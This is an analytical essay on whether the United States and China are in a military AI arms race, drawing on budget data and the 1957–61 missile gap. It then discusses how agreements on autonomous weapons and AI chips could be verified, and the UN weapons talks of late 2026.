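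Recent writers who see an arms race tend to assume it exists. For example, the Lowy Institute's September 2026 commentary *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* refers to the race in its title. Others mean a different race. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is about competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Companies could compete to build such AI without any army buying weapons.

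CEPA, a Washington research institute, goes further than Scharre and calls the phrase "arms race" a product of "intellectual laziness". It argues that AI "is not an arm" and that people who declare an arms race usually want more spending or want to criticise whoever is in office. Those are often their motives, but that doesn't settle whether there is a race. Engines are a general-purpose technology too, and Britain and Germany still raced to build battleships that ran on them. AI may be too broad a category for an arms race, but drones that find their own targets are arms.

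### Scharre's argument with current budgets

Even if it were current, Scharre's figure of 0.7 percent wouldn't meet Wallace's test, which concerns growth, because it measures only AI's share of the budget. If that share had risen from 0.1 percent two years earlier, spending would be growing extraordinarily fast. The figure does show that AI still accounted for little of the Pentagon's spending, which was part of Scharre's point.

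The share now depends on what the analyst counts and on whether Congress approves the Pentagon's one-time money for 2027. The full request is $1,450 billion, or about $1,100 billion without that money.

| What counts | Share of the full request | Share without the one-time money |
|---|---|---|
| AI, leaving out data centres and other infrastructure | 0.9 percent | About 1 percent |
| AI, with infrastructure | 4 percent | About 1 percent |
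| AI, drones and drone defence | 9 percent | About 3 percent |

The narrowest spending figure has hardly changed since 2020. The broadest is more than ten times Scharre's, but most of the difference comes from counting drones and data centres. Nearly all of that money is in the part of the budget that Congress seems unlikely to approve. *Coons: Congress 'Out Of Time' To Do Reconciliation* (Beinart, 2026) reports that the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel expects a final budget closer to $1 trillion.

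Growth is just as uncertain, because American spending on drones and drone defence will either triple or hardly grow, depending largely on one bill. According to ExecutiveGov, the request of more than $74 billion would triple the 2026 level, so that level must have been about $25 billion. Without the one-time money, the request is $21 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee would add $3 billion for drones and $2 billion for drone defence, bringing the total to $26 billion.

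Smaller budget lines show faster growth. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group began with $225 million and that the request for 2027 is $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much. Almost any new programme will grow by more than 10 percent in its second year, so Wallace's 10 percent threshold can't be applied to a single office. An analyst has to choose the budget category before looking at the growth rates.

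The latest figures on total military spending, which is what Wallace had in mind, don't show a race between the United States and China. SIPRI (2026) estimates that, after inflation, American spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025 while China's rose by 7.4 percent. China's growth was above Wallace's normal range but below the level of a race.

The fall in American spending is a little misleading, though. According to SIPRI's press release, reprinted by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, it happened mainly because the United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine, after $127 billion over the previous three years. Spending on America's own nuclear and conventional forces rose. The full request for 2027 would be a 42 percent rise, according to Janes, which is easily enough for one side of an arms race. But that implies a 2026 budget of a little over $1 trillion, so if the final 2027 budget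 is also close to $1 trillion, there will be almost no growth.

An arms race can also happen without a change in total spending. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, on giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. If the Pentagon moved $20 billion from fighters to drones, and China did the same, neither country's total would change. This shift has not gone far yet at the Pentagon. The Senate committee's summary lists $14 billion for the F-35 fighter and $6.2 billion under its heading for drones, although other drone money may appear elsewhere in the bill. Scharre told Rodriguez that the F-35 was the Pentagon's real top priority, which still seems fair given these figures.

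There is almost no data for testing whether China is in an arms race. The value of the PLA's public AI contracts rose by 12.5 percent between 2023 and 2024, in the months that CSET could compare. That is just above Wallace's threshold, but it covers only one year's growth in a small set of public notices.

Scharre's conclusion is still the better supported one, at least for military AI in the narrow sense, but it is less secure for drones. If Congress approved the one-time money and China's drone budget turned out to be growing at a similar pace, drone spending would meet the definition's requirement for speed. Analysts would still need to show that each side was responding to the other.

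### Rivalry, or something else

Two countries can arm at the same time because something else is pushing them both. Wallace's definition excludes growth that comes from domestic pressure, and it would be odd to count growth that comes from a useful new product or from somebody else's war. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Public data |
|---|---|---|
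| Reaction to a rival | Spending rises soon after news of the rival's weapons and goes on ways to defeat them | Speeches and some tenders; the intelligence that officials saw is secret |
| Domestic push | Money follows lobbying and local jobs, and keeps coming if the rival slows down | Fairly good for the United States, very poor for China |
| Commercial spillover | Armies buy soon after companies release products, even armies with no strong rival | Release dates are public, but many purchase dates are not |
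| War in Ukraine | Growth starts after February 2022, is fastest near Russia and goes on drones and jamming | Total spending by country, but very little on AI alone |

There is some evidence for all four. The best public evidence of a reaction concerns China. McFaul and Bresnick write that Chinese leaders think AI could help the PLA narrow the gap with the American military or overtake it, and the PLA's requests for ways to find submarines and track satellites look like responses to American strengths.

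The same documents also support commercial spillover as an explanation. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range that would work with DeepSeek, two months after the company's R1 model became famous worldwide. The unit's interest in "intelligent penetration" suggests that it had an enemy in mind, but the timing suggests that it was also responding to the news about DeepSeek. Private money is important in the West too. Bego cites an estimate that private defence investment passed $48 billion in 2025, and attributes investors' interest partly to the promise of government spending, so it is hard to tell whether investors are leading governments or following them.

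Bego also describes the war in Ukraine as a major reason for the new interest in military AI, and the spending totals are consistent with this. According to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026), military spending rose by 14 percent in Europe in 2025, compared with 8.1 percent in Asia and Oceania. Some governments also want AI of their own because they no longer trust foreign suppliers, including allied ones, a motive that Wallace's definition doesn't cover.

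American officials give several reasons at once. When the Pentagon presented its request for drones, its acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", DefenseScoop reported. In its explanatory statement, the Senate committee names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats and complains that the armed forces have been slow to learn from recent wars. Steckler mentions both the current wars and China's build-up. Stated reasons are also weak evidence, because officials who want money have an incentive to name a rival.

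Richardson's equations show why spending totals can't distinguish between these explanations. In the example, A spent 100 because it reacted to B with strength 0.2 and had other reasons worth 20. A country that ignored B but had other reasons worth 40 would also spend 100. The two countries would differ only when B changed its spending. If B spent 10 more, the first country would add 2 the next year and the second would add nothing. Nobody can measure military AI spending accurately enough to detect a change of 2 percent.

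A comparison between countries would be more practical. Suppose spending on military AI rose by 30 percent after 2022 in ten countries without a serious rival, and by 45 percent in the United States and China. The shared 30 percent would probably reflect the war and better commercial products, and the extra 15 percentage points would be a rough estimate of what rivalry added. Researchers would need yearly figures for all twelve countries, going back to about 2019 and based on one definition of AI. No such figures appear to exist. The United States could publish its own once it has worked out what its AI projects cost, but China's would still be missing.

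### The missile gap, 1957–1961

The United States has overestimated a rival's weapons before, in a case where the true number is now known. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile that could reach America, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to guess how many of these missiles the Soviet Union would build. They knew it had the technology and the factories, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about mass production, but U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country.

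| Date | American estimate of Soviet long-range missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 by mid-1959 at the latest, and 500 two or three years after the first ones |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961, 50 according to the Army and Navy, and 200 according to the Air Force |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| Later count | About 4 launchers in 1961 |

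The early estimates mostly described what Soviet factories could produce, but politicians and journalists treated them as forecasts of actual production. The first Soviet missile was huge, slow to fuel and expensive to base, so the Soviet Union built very few and waited for a better design. The Air Force, which would operate America's own long-range missiles, gave the highest of the August 1960 estimates.

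John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, an issue in the 1960 presidential election. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed but couldn't explain why without revealing secret sources. American satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and within about a year analysts had seen enough of the likely launch sites to cut the estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

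By then the fear had helped to speed up American missile programmes. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a total it settled on years after the estimate had collapsed, whereas in Richardson's equations correcting the error would have brought spending back down. So poor measurement can't have been the only cause, and the Air Force's ambitions and a new president's promises probably kept the programme going. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had still contributed to an arms race, in which the Soviet Union then built more than 1,000 long-range missiles of its own by about 1970.

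A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly argues that better intelligence about Nazi Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, which used 0.4 percent of America's economic output in 1944. It adds that AI experts could make the same mistake. This argument relies partly on hindsight, since Germany had excellent physicists and nobody in 1942 could be sure how little they had achieved. If a rival might be about to get a decisive weapon, it can be reasonable to do more than may prove necessary. But a government that does so should at least look for evidence that it can stop.

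### What would settle the question now

The missile gap lasted about four years and ended when satellites photographed the likely launch sites, but photographs can't show how good an army's software is. Scharre told Rodriguez that a government that sees three times as many aircraft on the other side may decide not to fight, but it can't easily tell whose swarming software is better without fighting. If so, errors could last much longer than they did in the 1950s, and each side would have more time to react to them. An army could also underestimate its rival's software, in which case it will spend less and may start a war it expects to win.

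Even ordinary military spending is disputed. BFM.ru's *Расходы Китая на закупку военной техники в 2024 году превысили расходы США* (2026) reports the American consultancy Long Term Strategy Group's finding that China spent more than the United States on buying military equipment in 2024. America's total military spending was almost three times China's. Both statements could be true, because military budgets also cover costs such as salaries and fuel, but the two statements would have very different effects in a debate about whether to spend more.

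A leaked Chinese budget or a defector with access to test results would help, but a rival could dismiss either as fake or out of date. A war would show what the software can do, but only after states had spent the money. A more basic difference from 1957 is that American agencies then wrote down how many missiles they expected and by when, so we know they were wrong. No government has published a comparable figure for the machine learning its rival has fielded, so even with perfect evidence we would have no official estimate to check.

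## What could be verified under an agreement

An arms agreement gives outsiders something definite to check, because each state has promised not to build or do a particular thing. People often confuse monitoring with verification, but a government can be good at monitoring and still be unable to verify much. Monitoring means gathering evidence by satellite, spying or inspection, while verification means using that evidence to judge, to a standard the parties accept, whether a state is keeping its promise.

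The dispute over the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, shows that detecting a violation can be much easier than proving it to other governments. As early as 2008, Russia began testing a missile that American officials later judged to violate the treaty. The United States accused Russia publicly only in 2014, named the missile in 2017 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied any violation, and American agencies couldn't show other governments all their evidence without revealing how they had obtained it.

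The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is deeply sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The delay over the Russian missile fits that account, but a "disclosure dilemma" could also explain it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) use that term in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* for the risk that a state will lose its ability to detect future cheating, or weaken other states' reasons to comply, if it reveals its evidence.

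An accuser also needs better evidence than an analyst, because a government that wrongly accuses a treaty partner may wreck a working agreement, while a research centre loses little if it wrongly calls a drone "probably" autonomous. If monitors watch 50 sites in an honest country, and each site independently has a 2 percent chance a year of producing something suspicious, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

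The evidence from the drones in Zaporizhzhia was strong enough for newspapers to report, but it would make a weak case under a treaty, because Ukraine, the accuser, held the wrecks and read the code. Russia could also argue that whoever sent the drone to a petrol station had exercised human control. A UN group of experts in Geneva has spent years drafting rules for such weapons. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a weapon even if a person sets the parameters of its targets, so it would probably have covered the drone. But the draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and wreckage can't show whether an attack met that standard because there is no agreement on what would meet it.

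### What an agreement might limit

| Limit on | Visible from outside | Needs inspection | What a software update could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class of weapon, such as armed drones above a certain weight | Size, factories, bases, rough numbers | Weapons in storage | Very little, if the limit is on hardware |
| A degree of autonomy | Almost nothing, apart from clues in wreckage | Code, settings and attack records | Everything, in minutes |
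| A use, such as nuclear command | Official policy | The command system itself | Everything, in secret |
| Large-scale training of models | Data centres, their power supply, some chip sales | What the chips are computing | Nothing physical, but better methods may need fewer chips |

Limits on hardware are the easiest to check, so negotiators have sometimes turned other limits into hardware limits. The SALT II treaty of 1979 required bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles to look different, in some way related to their function, from similar bombers that didn't. States could likewise agree that drones above a certain size must not attack without an operator, and then ban large drones that have no radio link. Such a rule wouldn't cover the cheap quadcopters and small attack drones that cause many of the deaths in Ukraine.

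A limit on autonomy comes closest to what campaigners want, but it is the hardest to check. In September 2026 the Geneva experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without human intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that in a network, a sensor may find a target, a program may confirm it and another machine may attack it, and all three may change from one hour to the next. Sari writes that which combination is the weapon "cannot necessarily be determined in advance". An inspector would therefore not know which machines to visit.

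The word "capable" is also ambiguous. It spares inspectors from proving which setting a crew used, which is the hardest thing to prove. But almost any drone with a camera and a decent processor could become capable after a software update, so the description could cover a large share of modern drones or only those with the right software installed today.

Nuclear command is different because states have little to gain from handing it to AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear power would let a rival inspect its command system, and outsiders can miss a great deal. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a nuclear strike if its leaders were dead, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993. Still, most leaders probably don't want a machine to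 be able to start a nuclear war without them, so they might well keep this promise without verification.

Large-scale training leaves the most physical evidence. A site with 70,000 modern chips running at 40 percent of peak performance would take about 41 days to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, while drawing around 100 megawatts. A state could not easily hide such a site, but it could conceal what it used the chips for.

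The speed of a violation matters as much as the chance of catching it. Suppose monitors have a 20 percent chance each year of detecting a banned programme:

> Chance of detection within five years = 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

That might deter a state from secretly building a missile factory, which takes years. But suppose an army can break the ban in ten days by loading new software onto drones it already owns. At the same rate of detection, the chance of catching it before it finishes is about 0.6 percent. To reach 67 percent in ten days, the rate of detection would have to be about 180 times as high. Monitors could still detect the violation later, but the army would already have the weapon and could remove the software before inspectors arrived.

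### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman explain why states often refuse better monitoring. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps the inspecting side win a war. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states will not reach a deal, even when both would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman support their argument with three cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great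 powers did limit battleships, which their spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

Other scholars put more blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks object to agreements because the inspections are too weak, and that this trade-off keeps the inspections weak. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test, since a politician who dislikes every agreement can always demand more inspections.

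Their model also shows what monitoring has to achieve. A state keeps to a deal if the likely cost of getting caught is at least as large as the temptation to cheat. Leaving out a small discount for the future, the condition is:

> Chance that cheating comes to light × value of the deal ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from being armed − cost of arming

The value of the deal is what the two sides save by not arming or fighting. Suppose it is 10, while being armed is worth 40 and a secret programme costs 1. In each period the programme has a 10 percent chance of success, which everyone would notice at once, and monitors catch 20 percent of the programmes that haven't yet succeeded. Cheating is therefore discovered 28 percent of the time (10 + 0.2 × 90). The state's expected loss from cheating is 2.8 (0.28 × 10) and its expected gain is 3 (0.1 × 40 − 1), so it cheats. If monitors caught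 25 percent, the expected loss would be 3.25 and the deal would hold.

Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is slow enough for the other side to react, which may not be true of software. If arming had a 90 percent chance of success in each period, the right side would be 35, and the deal would fail even if monitors caught every violation. Their assumption that everyone notices a success also fits battleships better than software updates. But if the gain from cheating were 5 instead of 40, the right side would be only 3.5, and even modest monitoring would be enough. A ban that is easy to break can survive if breaking it gains little, which is a good reason to think a promise about nuclear command would work better than one about target recognition.

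Inspections are also an unusually severe problem for recognition software, because showing the software to a rival could destroy most of its value. An inspector who saw inside a missile silo would learn something about the missile, but an inspector who copied the software could test decoys against it until one worked.

### Civilian and military technology that look alike

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, from such things as an object's size, how people make it and where they put it. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look more closely. When a technology is everywhere, a close look reveals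 more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves:

| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: agreements face the fewest obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

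Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". Satellites are an example, since a net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like a weapon for disabling a satellite.

The pattern fits history well, but 24 technologies in four groups is a small sample, and whoever judged how "integrated" each one was probably knew which had produced agreements. The theory deliberately leaves out politics, so it describes obstacles and doesn't predict what states will do. By its two tests, target-recognition software belongs in the dead zone, because farms, car makers and armies all use similar programs. Large data centres belong there too if the question is what they compute. But the chips in them come from very few manufacturers, which makes them easier to trace than software and perhaps a little more like nuclear material.

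### Proposals for checking weapons

The oldest detailed proposal would not require inspecting software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that states record each attack by a remotely operated weapon, including what the operator saw and ordered. The state would keep the record and give a treaty organisation only a hash of it, which would expose any later change. If an attack looked suspicious, the organisation could ask for the record and check it against the hash.

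Checking hashed records of human decisions would cover small models running on weapons, because the check doesn't depend on what the software can do. It would also let states keep most military secrets. But a hash can't show that a record was true when somebody made it, and a state could leave illegal attacks out of the records. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so no operator could have watched those attacks, and Russia would have had no records to hand over. A record might also show an officer approving a target after 20 seconds, as Israeli officers described doing with Lavender, and the parties would have to decide whether that counts as control.

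Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification*, published by CSET in 2021, describes how inspectors could check the weapon itself. They would examine only what Mittelsteadt calls "verification zones", the parts that AI must not control, such as the circuit that fires a missile. They could also look for AI chips and trace what the chips are connected to. After the inspection, anti-tampering methods would protect the approved code. A sensor could also pick up the processor's faint radio emissions, which would change if somebody ran a different program.

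Limiting the inspection in this way would let a state hide its radar and navigation software while showing that only a person can fire. It would work best on large weapons with a separate firing circuit. A small attack drone kills by flying into its target, so its steering is part of the weapon, and inspectors would have to examine almost the whole drone. Finding a Jetson board would prove little, for the same reasons that it is poor evidence in wreckage. There is also a military objection to requiring a person to fire, because a drone that needs a person's signal cannot attack once the enemy jams it.

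Inspectors could check even a large drone fleet with a small random sample. If an army had illegally altered 1 percent of its 60,000 drones, checking 300 at random would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered drone. But unless the anti-tampering methods held, the army could alter all 60,000 the following week, and expensive sensors are unrealistic for drones that cost a few hundred dollars each.

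In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth accept that states will seldom open their code to rivals. They consider the more modest option of limiting things that outsiders can see: a weapon's physical features, its behavior, or the computing infrastructure behind it. A rule that autonomous boats must keep a certain distance from foreign warships would be easy to check, because the warship's crew could measure the distance. Such rules cover weapons that carry small models, but they restrict what the weapons do without restricting the models themselves. Verification probably can't go further at present for most weapons already at the front.

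### Proposals for checking chips and data centres

More recent work focuses on large AI models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere describe six ways to check that states follow rules on using thousands of advanced chips to train and run models. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. The methods are meant to confirm a few facts, such as how much computing a training run used, without revealing the model.

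Using several methods makes sense because any one of them can miss a violation. If six independent methods each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 88 percent of the time. The methods would be much less independent if a state built a secret data centre, because monitoring devices are no help at a site the inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies.

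Some of the simpler technology already exists. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software to estimate which country a chip is in, partly from how long the chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. However, the software was to be optional, and smugglers are unlikely to install it. A chip's location also doesn't show whether a hospital or an army is using it.

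The most ambitious proposal is a November 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI. It would put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under international monitoring. The PLA laboratory that requested 16 H100s in 2025 would have been exactly at this limit.

Chip monitoring would not cover the small models on drones. Training a mid-sized YOLOv8 detector on 557 pictures, as Gupta and colleagues did with the Chinese images of American destroyers, takes roughly 10¹⁶ operations for a hundred passes through the pictures. That is a billionth of the 10²⁵ operations that a frontier model needed in 2023, and someone with a gaming computer could do it in an evening. Chip monitoring could limit the future large language models that armies use for planning, intelligence and cyberattacks, but not existing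 ones, because anyone can copy a finished model. Agreements on data centres and on autonomous weapons would therefore need separate methods of verification, and success with one would be little evidence of success with the other.

### The talks in late 2026

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so in practice each state has a veto.

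The experts' draft of December 2025 contained no inspections. States were to review the legality of their own weapons, review significant modifications, and investigate incidents themselves. The draft also encouraged them to share their review practices. In September 2026 the group adopted a final report after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua story, relays a Washington Post account that American and Russian diplomats, with about ten lawyers each, had several clauses removed on the last day. These included one that weapons should work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and one that people should review targets chosen by AI before a strike. A Chinese state agency has an obvious interest in repeating this, but Austria complained publicly of the same thing. According to a machine-made transcript on the United Nations' *Seventh Review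 Conference of the High Contracting Parties* page, its delegate said that a few countries had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

The removed clauses matter for verification because reliability is one of the few requirements that a test could measure, and Gubrud and Altmann's records would document a human review of targets. At the same UN meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Letting every state set its own standard would leave other states with nothing to verify.

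Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons looked strong before the review conference in November. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported that 163 countries had voted in October for a UN resolution on the subject, and that a Peruvian ambassador had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument "or open to negotiating" one, which is a weaker commitment.

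The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding.

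*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss government statement calling the result "a significant step forward". Løvold, who criticises the outcome in a newsletter, argues that the process lets Russia or the United States veto binding rules. That is right, but they could also have vetoed them under a mandate to "negotiate". The bigger loss may be that few people will discuss verification for two more years.

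Support for the declarations issued at summits on responsible military AI has also declined. Both the United States and China endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. None of the declarations is binding or provides for verification.

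Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. It would probably have clearer rules, but the states with the most advanced weapons could stay out. An agreement with those states is possible even when relations are bad. A 2021 article in War on the Rocks points out that states have agreed on arms control in tense times as well as calmer ones. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises her new book's argument that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can create an opportunity for an agreement.

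### Transparency without verification

States could also tell each other more without agreeing to any limits. These confidence-building measures might include publishing their rules on autonomy, announcing large drone exercises, reporting accidents, and setting up a hotline for alarming incidents with unmanned vehicles. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Scharre suggest an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding dangerous encounters.

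These measures require no access to anyone's code, so they largely avoid the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. They can help even when incomplete. In the earlier example of two rivals, country A's overestimate of B's spending eventually raised A's spending from 100 to 140 and B's from 100 to 120. If B's disclosures halved that error, A would settle at about 118 and B at about 109, so more than half of the extra spending would disappear.

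States would have the same reasons to exaggerate or conceal under an agreement as they do now, so their disclosures are most useful when outsiders can compare them with other evidence. If a government published its yearly spending on military AI, using a fixed definition, analysts could check the figure against tenders and company accounts, and a large discrepancy would embarrass the government. Analysts could not check a general promise to use AI responsibly in this way.

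Transparency has sometimes led to verification. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states agreed to announce military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, but without inspections. In Stockholm in 1986, the same states accepted short-notice inspections that a country could not refuse. The Soviet Union had a new leader by then, so the earlier announcements were not solely responsible for this change, but they had given diplomats a working system to extend.

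The Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons is one of the best existing examples of transparency, but for now it is in doubt. The 2023 version contains several requirements like those that disappeared from the Geneva text. Officials were due to update it by early September 2026 but had published nothing by the end of that month. If they publish the new version, anyone can compare the two and see which requirements are gone.
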